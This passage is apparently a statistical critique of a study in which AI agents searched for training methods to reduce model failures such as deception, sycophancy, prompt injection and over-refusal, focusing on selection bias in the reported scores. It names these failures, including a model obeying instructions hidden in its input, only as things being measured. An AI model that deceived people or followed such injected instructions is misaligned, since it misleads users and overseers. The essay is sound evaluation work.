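The study used three kinds of test in turn. The agents first improved their methods against the leaderboard benchmarks, seeing the scores but not the test questions. For each failure, the researchers then took the leading methods (three, according to an appendix) and picked the one that did best on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. They then tested that method with Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises a scenario to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The researchers did not use the Petri results to select anything in the main study.

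| Figure | What chose the method | Free of selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard score | The same benchmarks | No, it is the best of 44 to about 220 |
| Held-out score of the leaderboard's top method | The leaderboard benchmarks | Yes |
| Held-out score of the method picked for Petri | The leaderboard, then the held-out benchmark | No, it is the best of about three |
| Held-out score of that method on a larger model | The leaderboard, then the held-out benchmark | Partly, since the model is new but the questions aren't |
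| Petri score | The leaderboard, then the held-out benchmark | Yes |

With 200 questions and three equally good methods that each pass half of them, picking the best method by its score on the held-out benchmark would overstate that score by up to 3 points. Some of that overstatement could carry over to the larger model, because questions that suit a method on one model may suit it on another.

### The held-out and audit results

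The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The study gives these scores only in a plot, but improvement on all ten is strong evidence that the methods help on average.

Some held-out benchmarks are weaker evidence than others. For power seeking and for privacy, the held-out benchmark is a separate part of one that the agents had already worked on. The one for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, may be too easy. In a side experiment, a team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winning model closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second and −12% on a third, so the researchers concluded that it hadn't learned a general fix. It still closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark.

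A fresh test on the same benchmark would not have exposed this weakness, because the gain of 71 points was far too large to be luck. The method worked, but only on some kinds of attack. A similar experiment with jailbreaks had the same result. Three teams each worked on a single benchmark. Their winners improved on that benchmark, but the winners' average change on other measures was close to zero.

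The trained models did better in the Petri audits for almost every failure and conversation length. The study gives scores for two failures, based on 100 three-turn audits of each method. Lower scores are safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Median method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.42 ± 0.64 | 5.65 ± 0.61 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the winning method closed about 86% of the gap to the best possible rating of 1, close to its leaderboard figure of 79%. For deception it closed only 28%, compared with 82% on the leaderboard. If the untrained model's rating is as noisy as the winner's, the interval for the 28% runs from about 15% to 42%. The rating scale may not be even, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the difference between 28% and 82% is much too large for the winner's curse alone to explain, and most of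 it is probably because Petri tests deception differently from the benchmarks.

On Petri, the winning method for deception was also no safer than the median one. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: the benchmarks may stop being informative above a certain level, the small models may be close to their limit, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect. A fourth could be that the winner's top score was partly luck, which would increase its lead on the leaderboard but not on Petri. The data cover only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

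### How much the leaderboard could overstate

When comparing the agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150, "so it is biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". They don't say by how much. A rough estimate for deception, where the winner closed 82% of the gap, needs several assumptions:

- each of the three benchmarks has 200 independent examples that a model either passes or fails
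- the untrained model passes half of them, so a model that closes 82% of the gap passes 91%
- the winner does equally well on all three benchmarks
- the errors are normally distributed, and each method's training run is typical of that method.

The standard error of a 91% pass rate is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200), or 2.0 points. Dividing by the gap of 0.5 doubles it to 4.0 points on the scale of the gap closed, and combining three benchmarks reduces it to 2.3. As in the running example, error in the shared baseline hardly matters.

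The largest of 150 independent errors averages 2.65 standard errors. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) shows that the same calculation applies to a search with any number of rounds if no candidate truly improves on the starting model. The table also gives results for a winner that closes 26% of the gap, the figure for sycophancy, assuming equal gains on three such benchmarks.

| Assumption about the 150 methods | Overstatement for a winner at 82% | Overstatement for a winner at 26% |
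|---|---|---|
| All equally good, with independent errors | 6.2 points | 10.4 points |
| All equally good, with half the error variance shared | 4.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Only twenty as good as the winner and the rest far behind, with half the error variance shared | 3.1 points | 5.2 points |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because scores rose during the search and the early methods had little chance of winning. For deception, a true figure of 76% to 79% is therefore plausible. If the untrained model passed 80% of the examples instead of half, these deception estimates would be about 1.6 times as large. They also leave out luck in training and the possibility that later methods inherit an earlier one's lucky fit to the same questions.

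The sycophancy figure is less certain than the table suggests, because the gains were very uneven. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, so an overall geometric mean of 26% implies only about 8% on the third. Under the same assumptions, that 8% has a standard error of 7 points. Lowering or raising it by one standard error would change the overall figure to 14% or 32%. Because a geometric mean is very sensitive to the weakest benchmark, picking the top score favours methods that got lucky on that benchmark.

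Repeating the search and averaging the results doesn't remove the bias. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the deception gap in the main run and 85% on average over several runs. This shows that the main run wasn't unusually good. But each run's figure is the highest score from its own search, so the average is too high for the same reason as the main run's figure.

### The comparison with human researchers

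For the human baseline, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The study trained each idea with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

The winner's curse doesn't overturn most of these results. The agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 79% compared with 15% on prompt injection. On deception they closed 82% compared with 68%, and that 14-point lead is still larger than any overstatement in the table. The lead on sycophancy is also 14 points (26% to 12%), but luck on one weak benchmark could account for much of it.

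A bigger problem is that the agents and the humans did different tasks. The agents could see their scores and try again about 150 times, while the humans submitted their ideas without any feedback. The researchers therefore say they treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. The data support this weaker claim well.

Anthropic's public summary repeats the point about feedback but omits the one about taking the best of 150. It also compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the humans. The 85% is the average of the best scores from several searches, while the 20% is the average over all six human ideas. Comparing the best with the best would give 82% for the agents and 68% for the humans.

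The study also reports that the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). This is probably an underestimate, because a single lucky score counts as overtaking. The average also includes failures where every human idea scored zero. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours.

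### The run on an early Claude model

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to make an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 safer. The checkpoint had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and it tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

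This time the agent's target was a Petri audit covering ten failures, so the winner was chosen and measured with the same audit. Its 65% is therefore a leaderboard score, with no later test to confirm it. The released model's 72% is a single score that, as far as the study reports, nobody selected for being high. Correcting for selection would lower the 65% and leave the 72% unchanged, so the true gap is probably larger than 7 points.

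The study gives no standard error for the 65%. If it were 2 points, and 50 solutions were equally good with independent errors, the overstatement would be 4.5 points and the true remaining gap would be between 11 and 12 points. The agent would still have closed about 60% of the original gap, so there is little doubt that it made the checkpoint safer by this measure, but the claim that it nearly matched the released model is doubtful.

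Another difference is that the agent worked only on what the audit measures, whereas Anthropic trained the released model for many other purposes. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but that figure compares training to address ten measured failures with training for everything the released model has to do. The full study says that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

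The same method, applied to two larger open models, shows how a search can exploit a noisy limit. A model failed the check if it refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model. In one run, the lower end of the winner's interval for such refusals was 1.024, exactly the limit. In the other, the winner passed by 0.001, and the researchers note that this result is partly noise. Many higher-scoring submissions failed the check, so the search tended to favour models that only just passed, some of them probably by luck.

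### The figures that would complete the study

The study already does more than most to keep selection out of its conclusions. File permissions kept the held-out questions away from the agents, and each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result. The researchers reserved a final test for the main experiments, published the number of attempts and acknowledged the bias in their best scores. A few more figures would answer most of the remaining questions:

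- Each winner's score on new questions from the leaderboard benchmarks. This would measure the overstatement directly and would take only ten evaluations if enough questions are available.
- Each winning method's results with three training seeds, as the human ideas had.
- The held-out and Petri scores for all ten failures as numbers with intervals, and the same scores for the best human ideas.
- The change in each winner's general ability, compared question by question, with an interval.
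- Human grades for a sample of the Petri conversations, to check whether the judge is equally reliable on trained and untrained models.
- A new audit of the improved Opus checkpoint and the released model, using scenarios and a judge that played no part in the search.

A control run would show how much of the gain comes from the procedure itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* suggests running the same search with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help. *Phantom Gains* (2026) put an unchanged model through the same steps as a model training on its own output. It found seven measurement errors, each of which reversed a reported finding when the matching control was missing.

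For the Anthropic study, a good control would be a method from the middle of the leaderboard, scored 150 times on different samples of questions. The difference between its best score and its average would show how much luck alone can add to a score. An untrained model would be a poor control, because the geometric mean is zero whenever a single benchmark fails to improve.
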